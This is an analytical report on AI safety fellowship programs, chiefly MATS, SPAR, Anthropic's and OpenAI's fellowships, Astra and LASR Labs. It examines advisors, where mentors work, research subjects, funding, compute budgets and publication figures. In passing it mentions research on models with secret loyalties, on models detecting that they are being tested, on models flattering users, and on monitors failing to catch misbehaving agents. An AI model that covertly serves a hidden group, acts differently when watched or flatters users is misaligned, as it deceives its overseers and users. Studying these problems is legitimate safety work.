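MATS originally published its account of the system without naming any advisors. In the comments, one reader objected that the summary statistics were nearly useless to anyone wanting to check the chain of trust independently. One learns little about an advisor's judgment from knowing that they have worked at a lab or are interested in control. The reader suggested letting advisors choose to be named, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, does with the people who recommend its grants.

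MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisors without their consent, because it wanted honest ratings "without fear of bias or reprisals". It compared the arrangement to anonymous peer review, whose integrity depends on the editors. In this case, MATS staff and the program's main funders filled the editors' role. The reader answered that anonymous peer review is a recent invention without a great track record.

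The comparison with journals is also weak because a journal publishes the papers it accepts, so readers can judge them, whereas nobody outside MATS can compare the proposals of successful mentors with those it turned down. The reader hadn't asked for individual scores, which there is a much better case for keeping private.

MATS later released ten of the 12 names. The other two advisors asked not to be named.

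Two of the ten named advisors worked at frontier labs at the time, Ethan Perez at Anthropic and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind. An earlier MATS advertisement lists Adam Gleave at FAR AI, a research nonprofit, and Buck Shlegeris at Redwood. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research. The other five are Michael Aird, Lawrence Chan, Lewis Hammond, Alex Lawsen and Lee Sharkey, none of whom appears to have worked at a lab. Two more advisors are unnamed, so between two and four of the 12 were lab staff.

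For summer 2025, MATS kept all ten advisors and added Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Ben Garfinkel, Caspar Oesterheld, Jesse Clifton and Nate Thomas. None of the five seems to have worked at a frontier lab. That would mean only two of the 15 named advisors come from the labs, so people outside the labs clearly have most of the votes at this step.

However, many of the advisors are also mentors. Shlegeris, Perez, Sharkey, Hobbhahn and Nanda all appear on MATS's July 2025 list of confirmed mentors for winter 2026. MATS requires advisors to declare conflicts of interest and ignores any rating they give themselves. But an advisor with no conflict to declare can still prefer applicants who share their view of which research is worth doing. Having established mentors rate newcomers therefore favours existing research agendas, wherever those agendas came from. MATS also gave places to some lower-scoring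 applicants, which works against this advantage, but it doesn't report how many.

The names also don't show whether lab advisors rated lab applicants more generously. MATS could check this in its own records by comparing the scores each advisor gave to lab applicants and to other applicants. Its account breaks acceptances down by subject but not by employer, though the breakdown by employer would bear most directly on the extension reading.

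### Where the mentors work

This section counts anyone who lists a frontier lab as lab staff, even if they also have a university post. MATS, for example, lists Roger Grosse under Anthropic with the title of associate professor, so he counts as lab staff. Anthropic's fellows don't, because Anthropic doesn't employ them. The section counts each named MATS mentor once, including those who share a stream.

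In July 2025 MATS named 46 confirmed mentors for winter 2026 but did not list their employers. Most are well known in the field, and going by their publicly known jobs, about 22 worked at the three main labs. About 11 were at Google DeepMind, about eight at Anthropic and most of the remaining few at OpenAI. The exact total depends on the date, because some mentors, including Tomek Korbak, changed jobs that year. MATS published the list months before the cohort began and may well have confirmed its most prominent mentors first, so the full cohort could have had a smaller share of lab staff.

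More recent stream listings include 11 mentors from Anthropic and, tentatively, 18 from OpenAI. Together they would make up 29% of a cohort with 100 mentors, like that of summer 2026, before counting anyone from Google DeepMind. Lab employees probably make up between a third and a half of MATS mentors, a much larger share than they have among the named advisors.

Ten biographies on the autumn 2026 mentor page show a very different mix of employers. MATS lists one mentor at OpenAI and three at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy that has also funded MATS. The others work at organizations such as the evaluation nonprofit METR, the University of Oxford and small biotechnology companies. At least six of the ten specialize in biosecurity, so they aren't representative of the program.

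Program-wide percentages can change without affecting fellows in a particular track. Autumn 2026 was the first cohort with tracks for biosecurity and for founding new organizations, and few people in those fields work at frontier labs. Adding such tracks lowers the labs' share of mentors even if the Empirical track, where fellows run experiments on language models, has as many lab mentors as before.

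SPAR is easier to measure because its mentors list their affiliations. Some mentors offer several projects (Charles Martinet of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative offers six), so this count is of projects rather than people. Of the 137 projects that SPAR listed for spring 2026, two have a mentor from a frontier lab (Rishub Jain and Elizaveta Tennant, both of Google DeepMind). Tennant also lists University College London and independent work. No mentor lists OpenAI, and none lists Anthropic as an employer, but another six projects have a mentor who is an Anthropic fellow. Including those brings the total to eight, or 6%. Just under 60 projects have a mentor at a university.

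The labs have very few mentors in SPAR and many in MATS. Adding the two programs together would understate the labs' role, because SPAR mentees work part time and MATS fellows work full time.

Mentors also move between the programs. Eleven of the 137 SPAR projects have a mentor who lists MATS as an affiliation. Gary Abel of Fourth Eon, who works on screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, has mentored for SPAR, MATS and two other programs. If mentors shape which subjects fellows study, these links matter more than the program's name, since the same person can offer much the same work to fellows in several places.

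### Subjects on offer and the labs' priorities

The labs also try to influence outside research by publishing what they want studied. Anthropic refers readers interested in its research priorities to its fellowship advertisement, the program's launch announcement and a separate set of recommendations. Its stream in MATS covers AI control, scalable oversight, model organisms (models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it), model internals, model welfare and security. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the list of priorities it announced with its fellowship.

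The table compares these two lists with the subjects MATS and SPAR offer. The last column counts projects by SPAR's own subject tags, and a project can have more than one.

| Subject | Anthropic's MATS stream | OpenAI's fellowship | MATS, autumn 2026 | SPAR, spring 2026 (of 137) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI control | Listed | Partly, as oversight of agents | Empirical track | 15 |
| Scalable oversight | Listed | – | Empirical track | 2 |
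| Interpretability | Listed, as model internals | – | Empirical track | 19 (mechanistic) |
| Evaluations | – | Listed | Empirical track | 20 |
| Security | Listed | Partly, under severe misuse | Own track | 19 |
| AI welfare | Listed | – | Anthropic stream | 6 |
| Biosecurity | – | Partly, under severe misuse | Own track | 13 |
| International governance | – | – | Policy & Governance track | 22 |

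A dash is weak evidence that a lab has no interest in a subject. Anthropic runs evaluations, for example, although the list for its MATS stream doesn't name them, and that list ends with "and more".

SPAR's list doesn't look like a copy of either lab's. Around 40 of its 137 projects have a governance or policy tag, and the most common tag in the table is international governance, which neither lab mentions. Many of the international governance projects are about how countries could verify an agreement to limit AI development, for example by tracking chips or detecting secret training runs. Scalable oversight, which Anthropic lists, has only two projects, and one of them is Jain's. This mix of areas is roughly what the independence reading predicts.

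MATS's Empirical track is much closer to the labs' lists. It covers control, interpretability, scalable oversight, evaluations, red-teaming and robustness, and at least one of the two companies wants people to work on each of these. MATS also puts the labs' safety and alignment teams first among the intended audiences for the track's results, ahead of governments and the wider machine learning community.

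Some streams within the track depart from the labs' lists. One is about secret loyalties, where a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group. It aims partly to ensure that AI companies have adequate security against attempts to install them. A company could want this research for its own protection but could also have reasons to avoid it, since its own staff are among the people best placed to install a secret loyalty.

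The mentors of another stream chose their subject largely because they expect companies to neglect it. They want to make models better at conceptual reasoning, which deals with questions whose answers are hard to check, such as how society should be organized. The mentors argue that companies already have strong incentives to improve coding and some kinds of forecasting, while ordinary training may do little for conceptual reasoning or even make it worse by teaching models to flatter users. This stream is evidence that labs do not set the subjects for the whole track.

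The differences are larger outside the Empirical track. The autumn 2026 cohort included streams on stockpiling protective equipment against engineered pathogens, on the cost-effectiveness of measures against pandemics, on forecasting scenarios that build on the *AI 2027* report, and on ARC's mathematical work. These subjects would be unusual priorities for a lab's alignment team, though labs may welcome the research.

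Garg's analysis of fellowship projects covers MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labels each project or mentor stream with research themes.

This is a sensible way to map the subjects, but the sample is incomplete for studying lab influence because none of the four programs belongs to a lab. It leaves out the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships, where the labs influence the subject most directly. SPAR could also easily dominate the totals unless the entries are weighted by the number of fellows or their hours, because one round of SPAR has 137 projects, while Anthropic's stream in MATS has 11 mentors and may be a single entry.

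### Why shared subjects don't show who led whom

Even a perfect match between a fellowship's subjects and a lab's would be weak evidence that the lab had set the agenda, partly because labels such as "evaluations" are so broad that two projects can share one and have nothing else in common. A mentor who had never read a lab's list of priorities would probably still choose a subject on it.

Outsiders may also respond to a lab's published work without being asked. Two researchers at LawZero, a nonprofit, offered a SPAR project on why models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, citing reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on their own models. Another project builds on a Google DeepMind benchmark, and a third imitates the hard-to-read reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. At least seven of SPAR's 137 project descriptions name or cite a particular lab's research or models, while only two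 projects have lab mentors.

The labs influence what other researchers study, but they don't control it. They have the newest models, so they are often the first to report a strange behavior, which others then study. Ideas from outside the labs also spread through the same list. For example, the LawZero mentors and a pair at Cornell University both offered projects on emergent misalignment, the effect described in the paper that Daniel Tan co-wrote as a MATS fellow.

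Some of the overlap also comes from the same people appearing on both sides of the comparison. Perez works on safety at Anthropic, advised MATS on its choice of mentors and supervises fellows in the Anthropic stream. Anthropic's interests match the subjects of that stream partly because both include Perez's work, so the match doesn't help decide between the extension reading and the mentor reading.

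Interpretability shows how hard it is to establish the direction of influence between labs and fellowships. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Smith, Nanda, Conmy and five others, announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks over the past year. The team now worked on problems that stand directly in the way of making advanced AI go well, with empirical feedback on its progress. Nanda's MATS listing for summer 2026 describes the same approach, and Conmy's stream tests interpretability methods on safety problems. The fellowship seems to have followed the lab's change of direction.

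MATS had chosen its mentors for winter 2024–25 before most of that change took place, and interpretability already had the lowest acceptance rate of any track, so one could equally argue that MATS lost interest in the field first. The comparison is imperfect, though, because MATS was turning down interpretability mentors in general, while the DeepMind team was changing the kind of interpretability it did.

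Nanda was both the head of the DeepMind team and one of the 12 MATS advisors. By the summer 2026 listing, Nanda had worked with about 60 MATS fellows, whose results could have helped change minds at DeepMind. Nanda could equally have brought the team's new priorities to the fellows, or everyone involved may have read the same disappointing papers.

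## Who pays for the fellows and their computing

Going by published grants, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the biggest funder of fellowships that AI labs don't run. It also employs several of the mentors at MATS. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for their own programs. Governments mostly support alignment research through grants to projects, and the labs contribute to some of those grants.

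### Philanthropic grants

The largest grant went to Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR. In 2026 Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, and described it as one of the funder's largest commitments to building up the AI safety field. SPAR will get only part of the money, because Kairos also supports university groups, runs workshops and plans an incubator for new organizations. The announcement doesn't list amounts for each program. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 mentees.

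Coefficient Giving's first grant to the program that became MATS was $250,000, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records two grants from June 2024 totaling $3,382,029, for the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 cohorts. It also lists two later grants totaling $2,321,550 for the winter cohort's research projects, or about $30,000 for each of the 77 fellows. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* lists $660,000 for the same purpose in December 2024. This is probably one of those two later grants, since Good Ventures provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, so it shouldn't be added to their total.

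MATS thanked Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Foresight Institute for their donations in 2024. It also thanked Craig Falls and several people who gave through Manifund, a site for funding projects. No frontier lab is on the list, though lab employees could still have given through Manifund or the Long-Term Future Fund, which both pass on other people's money. The list is also two years old, and MATS doesn't name any funders in its announcements for the summer 2026 and winter 2027 cohorts.

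Some of the philanthropists have also invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led the company's first funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Good Ventures, took part in it. Both were giving money to AI safety before Anthropic existed, so these investments are weak evidence that they support fellowships for Anthropic's benefit. They do show that philanthropic funding can come from people with ties to the labs.

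Constellation, which runs Astra, has received two grants totaling $16.75 million for its programs and operating costs and another $3.2 million for general support, according to Open Philanthropy. These grants fund the whole center, including its workshops and research, so they are a poor guide to Astra's cost. Constellation also hosts the Berkeley workspace for Anthropic's fellows and manages their applications and interviews. Unless the companies pay their full share of the overhead, philanthropists are subsidizing the lab programs a little.

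The grants in London are smaller. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* lists a grant of £230,010, enough for about 15 living allowances at LASR's winter 2027 rate. Open Philanthropy reports that another £563,600 went to the London Initiative for Safe AI, the shared office where LASR's participants work.

These grants to Kairos, MATS, Constellation, LASR and the London office total about $77 million, all from one grantmaker. They cover different years and many activities besides fellowships, so the total doesn't measure spending on fellows. The programs have separate staff, mentors and application forms, but they depend on the same source of money.

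### Lab and government money

Anthropic pays its fellows a stipend and covers their computing and other research expenses. It has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. At its 2026 rates, 200 fellows would cost about $25 million in stipends and computing, though the earliest cohorts may have had different terms. That is about half the Kairos grant, so one lab's program is already large compared with the philanthropic ones. OpenAI promises a monthly stipend and computing support, but its announcement refers applicants to the application form for the amounts.

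Governments support the fellowships mainly through their employees' time. Three of the nine current and recent supervisors that LASR Labs names work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's main grant program, The Alignment Project, funds research projects instead of fellowships. It has more than £27 million, and AISI lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Canadian and Australian public bodies, and several philanthropies among the project's backers. OpenAI is giving £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first awards went to 60 projects in eight countries.

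The UK AI Security Institute says individual grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients can also get cloud computing, credits for commercial models and help from the institute's alignment team in shaping their projects. The smallest grant is worth slightly more than the most MATS will spend on a technical fellow's stipend and computing in its winter 2027 program.

### The cost of one fellow

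The table gives the published rates as rounded monthly figures, counting a month as four and a third weeks. It leaves out housing, office space, program staff and mentors' time.

| Program | Length | Stipend per month | Computing per month | Stipend and computing for the whole program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program, 2026 | 4 months | $16,700 | About $15,000 | $127,000 |
| Astra, empirical fellows | 5 months | $8,400 | About $15,000 | $117,000 |
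| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $5,400 | $4,300 | $27,000 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 | $8,000 | $30,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical | 12 weeks | $6,400 | Up to $16,000 | Up to $62,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027, non-technical | 12 weeks | $6,400 | Up to $8,000 | Up to $40,000 |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | 13 weeks | £5,000 | Not stated | £15,000 for living costs alone |

Anthropic pays its US fellows $3,850 a week, more than two and a half times the MATS stipend for winter 2027. The real gap is smaller because MATS also covers housing, meals and travel, while Anthropic's advertisement lists benefits but no housing. Anthropic can't sponsor visas for its fellows, but MATS helps with them, so only MATS may be open to someone without the right to work in the US, UK or Canada.

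MATS has raised its computing budgets much faster than its stipends. It offered each fellow $12,000 of computing for the whole 12 weeks in summer 2026, and $8,000 a month in the autumn. In winter 2027 the limit for technical fellows doubles to $16,000 a month, about 3.7 times the summer rate. The stipend fell slightly in the autumn and will be about 18% above its summer level in winter. Stipends and computing for a cohort of 120 would have cost about $3.2 million on the summer terms, and would cost up to $7.4 million on the winter terms if every fellow were technical.

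The extension phase costs more in stipends than the main program. MATS pays fellows $7,680 a month during the extension, or about $46,000 for six months and $92,000 for a year, and continues to provide computing support. Since more than 80% of fellows who apply for an extension get one, MATS needs funding that lasts long after the final talks.

Other programs have become more generous too. LASR Labs offered £11,000 for its 13-week program in summer 2026 and will offer £15,000 for the same length of time in winter 2027. Kairos told prospective mentors for autumn 2025 that SPAR could pay for their projects' computing but tried to keep these costs low. SPAR now plans to stop trying to keep them low and to hire research managers for less experienced mentors. Anthropic's rates seem to have stayed the same. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, an apparently later listing with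 rolling applications, gives the same stipend and computing budget.

Anthropic, Astra and MATS now all budget around $15,000 a month for a technical fellow's computing. The simplest explanation is that the fellows run similar experiments and need similar amounts of computing. The programs may also have copied one another, especially since Constellation helps run both Astra and the Anthropic program. MATS's figure is a maximum, while Anthropic's and Constellation's are approximate, so actual spending could differ more than the budgets do.

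If high-end chips rent for around $2.50 an hour, $15,000 pays for about eight of them running continuously for a month. That is enough to retrain many open models and run large numbers of tests, but far too little to train a model that competes with a lab's best. The models that Gupta and Jenner trained for *RL-Obfuscation* are about the right size for that budget.

A technical fellow at MATS in winter 2027 can spend about as much on computing each month as one of Anthropic's own fellows. This counts against one argument for the extension reading, that outsiders have to work for a lab to afford serious experiments. But MATS can match Anthropic only as long as donors keep paying, and part of their money goes to the labs whenever fellows buy access to commercial models.

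Researchers outside any fellowship get much less from the labs. They can apply to a separate OpenAI program for up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months. A fellow's monthly computing budget is about 15 times that. A newcomer without a well-funded university group may need a fellowship to run an experiment at all, which gives the people who select fellows and mentors more influence over what gets studied.

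### What fellows can and cannot use

Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-source models and public interfaces. The developer of an open model has released its weights (the numbers learned in training), so a fellow can read or change the model's internal activity, or retrain it to have some flaw. Public interfaces offer stronger models, but fellows can usually see only how those models behave. OpenAI's fellows get credits but no internal access, so they face much the same limits.

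Many alignment questions fit within these limits. In one past project that Anthropic gives as an example, AI agents found exploitable flaws in blockchain contracts, which requires a capable model but not access to its internals. Another is on open-source circuits, the pathways inside open networks. Fellows can also build tests for dangerous abilities, train models to misbehave or compare ways of monitoring an agent without using confidential material.

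Fellows without internal access can't easily study the internals of the most capable closed models, how a dangerous tendency developed during a lab's training run, or how an unreleased model behaves. They also can't check whether a company's monitors catch its own agents misbehaving. OpenAI lists oversight of agents among its fellowship's priorities, but a fellow without that access would have to test an oversight method on a public model or in a simulated workplace, and the method might work there but fail on the systems OpenAI uses.

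Funders can't remove these limits by spending more, because fellows at Astra or MATS can't buy access to a lab's training records. By deciding what to release, the labs affect which questions fellows can study in every program, including programs the labs don't fund. These decisions mainly make some questions nearly impossible for outsiders to study, without determining which of the remaining questions they choose.

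The limits also affect how a result is followed up. When a fellow finds that a monitor fails on a small open model, someone has to test whether it also fails on a frontier model during ordinary training. Often only a lab can do this, so the lab decides whether the finding gets a realistic test.

Some fellows may get access to a company's internal infrastructure or data. Anthropic says its fellows "primarily" use outside infrastructure, which doesn't rule out some internal use, and some of the projects OpenAI's researchers suggest for their MATS stream use production data. If such projects go ahead, fellows in a philanthropically funded program could have better access to OpenAI's data than the fellows OpenAI pays itself.

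In some ways the restrictions make fellows more independent. Experiments that use only public tools can continue under another mentor or program, and other researchers can repeat them. A lab that keeps its systems closed can still offer supervision by its researchers and the prospect of a job, but it has fewer other advantages over an outside program.

### How far the money decides the research

Nine Anthropic mentors appear in both the company's own program and the MATS stream. Anthropic pays the fellows in its program, while MATS pays its fellows mostly with donors' money. If the payer decided the research question, the two groups of fellows would work on noticeably different things, but the published descriptions don't suggest that they do.

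In the MATS version, donors pay for work that a lab's employees have designed. Anthropic mainly contributes its researchers' time, which costs relatively little in salary. Its residency pays the equivalent of up to $500,000 a year, or about $240 an hour. At that rate, an hour of supervision a week costs less than $3,000 over 12 weeks. MATS may spend up to $62,000 on the same fellow's stipend and computing. Even if a mentor spends several hours a week, MATS pays much more than Anthropic, unless Anthropic also contributes money.

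This could be seen as a subsidy to Anthropic, which gets extra help with its research, or equally as a cheap way for a donor to train someone under an experienced researcher, with a public result at the end. Both can be accurate, and the donor's motive doesn't change who wrote the list of projects.

LASR is similar. Four of the nine supervisors it names list Google DeepMind or Anthropic as an employer, and two of those four also list another employer. Coefficient Giving has funded the program, and LASR's staff decide which supervisors to invite, but the projects come from the supervisors. Philanthropic funding is therefore poor evidence that research questions began outside the labs.

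Lab money can also pay for research on questions the lab didn't choose. When OpenAI announced its $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, it argued that outside teams can pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap" (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, 2026). OpenAI said its money would not influence how the fund selects projects. The nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the grant, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

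The timing partly supports OpenAI's assurance. The UK government announced OpenAI's contribution on 20 February 2026, the same day it announced the first 60 awards, so most of those decisions had probably been made before OpenAI had much chance to influence them. Later rounds will be a better test. A fund that gets a fifth of its money from one company has a reason to avoid annoying it, even if the company never comments on an application. The other backers reduce that pressure, though three of them, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, also have commercial interests in AI.

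Anthropic's own fellowship most clearly combines funding with control, since the company pays, offers its own researchers as mentors and requires projects to match its priorities. Outsiders still sometimes help to supervise, as Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI did on one past project. Astra's three lab mentors, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, all take part through their companies' own fellowships, according to Constellation. The other eight empirical mentors come from outside the frontier labs, five of them from Redwood Research. Constellation therefore seems to keep lab-mentored fellows in lab-funded programs, while MATS supports work with both lab mentors and outside mentors from the same donor-funded budget.

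Funders probably have more influence over which areas grow and who supervises than over individual projects. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, said in 2023 that funders' preferences partly shape the program's mix of mentors. MATS later compared its main funders to journal editors, which also suggests this kind of influence. Neither statement includes an example of a funder blocking a mentor or insisting on one. Funders could have this effect without intervening, because a program that needs a new grant every year or so knows roughly what its donors like.

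Kairos has been more open about its funder's influence. It thanked Coefficient Giving, and the grantmaker Asya Bergal in particular, for "substantially shaping the strategy underlying our new plans". Grantees tend to be generous in their thanks, so "substantially" may be a little strong, but Kairos is saying directly that the funder did more than approve a budget. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, says it gave grantees a lot of flexibility to explore different approaches in its early years in AI safety. Both accounts can be true if the funder has become more involved as the field and its grants have grown.

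The plans that Coefficient Giving helped to shape mostly concern people. Kairos wants more generalists, who can run projects and organizations, because it thinks they have become scarcer than researchers. It says MATS's track for founding and field-building is part of the same shift. These plans affect how many places go to research rather than other work, and so how much research the programs can produce, but they don't determine which experiments SPAR mentors propose.

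In governance research, the funder's staff also supervise fellows directly. Thirteen of the 34 mentors that Constellation lists for Astra's strategy and governance stream work at Coefficient Giving, more than at any other organization, while none of the 11 empirical mentors do. No frontier lab employee is on the governance list. That stream is well outside the labs' control, which fits the independence reading, but its fellows may be following a funder's priorities instead of a lab's.

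Bergal is one of those 13 mentors. Astra also helps fellows start organizations and raise money for them, and many of these fellows would probably apply to Coefficient Giving. A fellow who disagrees with the funder's priorities might therefore have to say so to a mentor whose employer could decide whether to fund the fellow's next project.

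## How much alignment research the programs publish

Papers are the easiest result of this spending to count. MATS, Anthropic and LASR Labs all advertise publication figures, but each counts differently.

### MATS's running totals

MATS updates its paper and citation totals when it invites applications. In a call that closed in October 2025, it reported more than 115 papers on the preprint site arXiv and 5,200 citations. By the call that closed in June 2026, it reported more than 200 papers and 12,300 citations. The table also includes the totals MATS gave in January 2026 and for the winter 2027 cohort. The h-index is the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each. The last h-index in the table comes from MATS's website.

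| Application deadline | People supported | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 450+ | 115+ | 5,200+ | 45 | 32 |
| January 2026 | 500+ | 160+ | 7,800+ | 49 | 40 |
| June 2026 | 527 | 200+ | 12,300+ | 62 | – |
| September 2026 | 631 | 215+ | 17,000+ | 79 | 59 |

In about a year, the number of papers rose by 87% and citations more than tripled. Part of the early rise in papers could come from a wider definition, because the first row counts only arXiv papers and the later rows count "papers" or "publications". MATS's project list includes essays, such as one on how to distribute wealth once AI does most of the work.

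A minority of the papers probably account for most of the citations. An h-index of 59 means that no paper outside the top 59 has more than 59 citations. If MATS has 215 papers, the other 156 can have at most about 9,200 citations in total, which leaves at least 7,800, or 46%, for the top 59. The real share is likely much higher, since few of the newest papers have had time to collect close to 59 citations.

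Many of the citations also seem to be for work that predates the growth of the fellowships. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications*, an unsigned analysis, gives the average number of citations per fellow for each cohort from winter 2023–24 to winter 2026. Multiplying these averages by the number of fellows gives about 6,800 citations, well under half of MATS's total. The analysis may miss some papers, but a gap that large suggests earlier fellows account for many of the citations. Three of the six papers at the top of MATS's project list date from 2023.

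### How many fellows publish

The same analysis shows how many fellows in each cohort have published anything since the program. It assigns each fellow to the last phase they took part in, which separates people who left after the main program from those who continued to the extension phase.

| Cohort | Published, left after main program | Published, went on to extension | Published, all |
|---|---|---|---|
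| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 65% |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 76% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 77% |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 59% |
| Winter 2026 | 12 of 87 (14%) | – | 14% |

The winter 2026 fellows had had about six months to publish, so their 14% rate doesn't show that the cohort was weak. MATS warns against comparing them with people who had had two years. Excluding that cohort, 203 of 295 fellows (69%) have published something.

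In the four older cohorts, 75% of fellows who did the extension have published, compared with 59% of those who didn't. More time is an obvious reason. MATS reported in its retrospective on the April to July 2024 extension that fellows generally felt they had only begun to build momentum after ten weeks and were far from publishable results. But MATS selects fellows for the extension, partly on their mentors' endorsement, so some of the gap would probably exist without the extra months.

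These rates may also include work that had little to do with MATS. A fellow might start a PhD after the program and publish on something else, and the analysis doesn't describe any step that would exclude that paper.

The share of Anthropic fellows who publish seems to have fallen as the program grew. When advertising the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. In the call for the January 2027 cohort, it said that over 65% of more than 200 fellows had published work from their fellowship.

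Unfinished projects could explain the whole difference between the old publication rate of 80% and the new rate of 65%. If Anthropic has had exactly 200 fellows, 65% is 130 people. That is 80% of about 163 fellows, so the old rate would still hold if the other 37 were people whose work wasn't out yet. Fellows who started in July would still have been in their four-month placements on 18 October, the deadline for January applications. Anthropic doesn't say whether it counts current fellows, but "more than 200 fellows have participated" suggests that it does.

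The two claims also measure slightly different things, since a fellow can produce a paper without having published it, or publish a tool or blog post without writing a paper. A real decline is still possible, for example if mentors have less time for each fellow, but delay is the more likely explanation given how few of MATS's newest fellows have published.

### Preprints, workshops and conferences

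A "published" paper may have had no peer review, light review or fairly demanding review. Researchers can post preprints without peer review, and workshops, which are small meetings attached to a conference, usually review papers lightly. The main programs of the largest machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis of the papers they accepted from 2019 to 2026.

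Every LASR team has to submit a paper, so acceptances are more informative than the number of papers, which mostly reflects the number of teams. LASR Labs reports that four of the five groups in 2023 had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR, that NeurIPS workshops accepted all five papers from 2024, and that NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from the spring 2025 cohort. In a later call, LASR Labs mentions three papers in the main program of NeurIPS 2025, including one chosen for a talk, and a best paper award at an ICML workshop.

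If those three papers are the half that NeurIPS accepted, the cohort wrote six. A 50% acceptance rate is about twice the usual rate, which is impressive for teams made up partly of newcomers. But if each paper had a 25% chance, six submissions would produce three or more acceptances about one time in six. LASR also has a reason to advertise its best cohort.

In a MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, about 64% of the 106 respondents whom MATS could match to a cohort said they had published since the program, but only about 33% reported a paper at a top conference. Responding was voluntary, and MATS thinks successful alumni were more likely to answer, so both rates are probably too high for alumni as a whole.

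In its retrospective on the 2024 extension, MATS reports that about 75% of the 36 fellows published their research in some form, which could be a blog post or code. It is unclear how many had peer-reviewed papers, because the retrospective gives the share as 57% of the whole cohort (about 20 fellows) in one place and 57% of those who had published (about 15) in another.

SPAR may well produce more papers than any of the other programs, but it has published too little data to check this. On its website, in *Research program for AI risks*, SPAR tells applicants that most projects lead to published papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors. The round that ended in December 2025 had more than 90 projects (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025, *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13*), and the next had 137. If "most" means more than half, those two rounds alone would lead to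 at least 114 papers, more than half the number MATS reports for its entire history. ICML and NeurIPS have accepted some SPAR papers, but Topaz and colleagues don't say how many.

### The share of the field

Estimating the fellowships' share of alignment research requires a count of all alignment papers, but most counts have no category for fellows. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), for example, draws on 1,178 papers about safety and reliability but divides them into corporate and academic work.

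Studies that group papers by institution can also miss fellows' work. *What holds AI safety together*, by social science PhD students, maps co-authorship in 200 hand-picked safety papers and finds that frontier labs published the most papers per institution but universities were the most central to the network. A commenter objected that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and asked whether the sample included work from fellowships. The students agreed that fellows might list their universities as their affiliation, which would make universities look more central than they are.

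*How much of ML research is about AI safety* comes closest to providing a usable total against which to compare the programs' output. The three conferences accepted 55,794 papers, and a language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. A second pass searched the full texts for a list of safety organizations, programs and funders and, where possible, chose one organization as each paper's leader.

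By this measure, MATS led 48 papers, more than any other organization. Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42. MATS's papers are about 2% of all the safety papers and about 8% of the roughly 600 linked to any organization or funder on the list.

MATS ranks first partly because of how papers are counted. A fellowship counts as the host even if it appears only in a paper's acknowledgments, while a company counts only if its researchers lead the paper. Counting any affiliation puts the labs well ahead, with Google DeepMind on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Google DeepMind's researchers therefore appear on 65 papers that the company didn't lead. The published summary doesn't give the number of those that are among MATS's 48, and that number would be more useful for judging lab influence than either ranking.

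In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available texts had a link to an organization or funder on the list, including the labs. All the fellowships together therefore contributed to at most about 16% of the papers, or 17% after allowing for the one in ten affiliations that the search is thought to miss. Their true share must be a good deal lower. Researchers with no visible tie to the safety organizations write most of the safety papers at these conferences.

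It is unclear whether the fellowships' share of conference papers has grown since 2024. The summary gives no yearly figures for MATS, and the number of safety papers the conferences accepted rose from 370 in 2024 to 999 in 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026. MATS's share has risen from zero in 2019, before the program existed. The share of papers with a link to any listed organization or funder has fallen since 2019, when it was 5 of 9.

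Counting only conference papers probably understates what fellows contribute to alignment research in the narrower sense. The classification includes large fields such as adversarial robustness (298 papers), but it puts only nine papers under AI control, five under model organisms and two under AI welfare, though Anthropic offers its fellows all three subjects. The classifier gives each paper one subject, so it may have put some control papers under monitoring or red-teaming. Much of the work in these areas appears only as preprints, workshop papers or blog posts, which the analysis leaves out.

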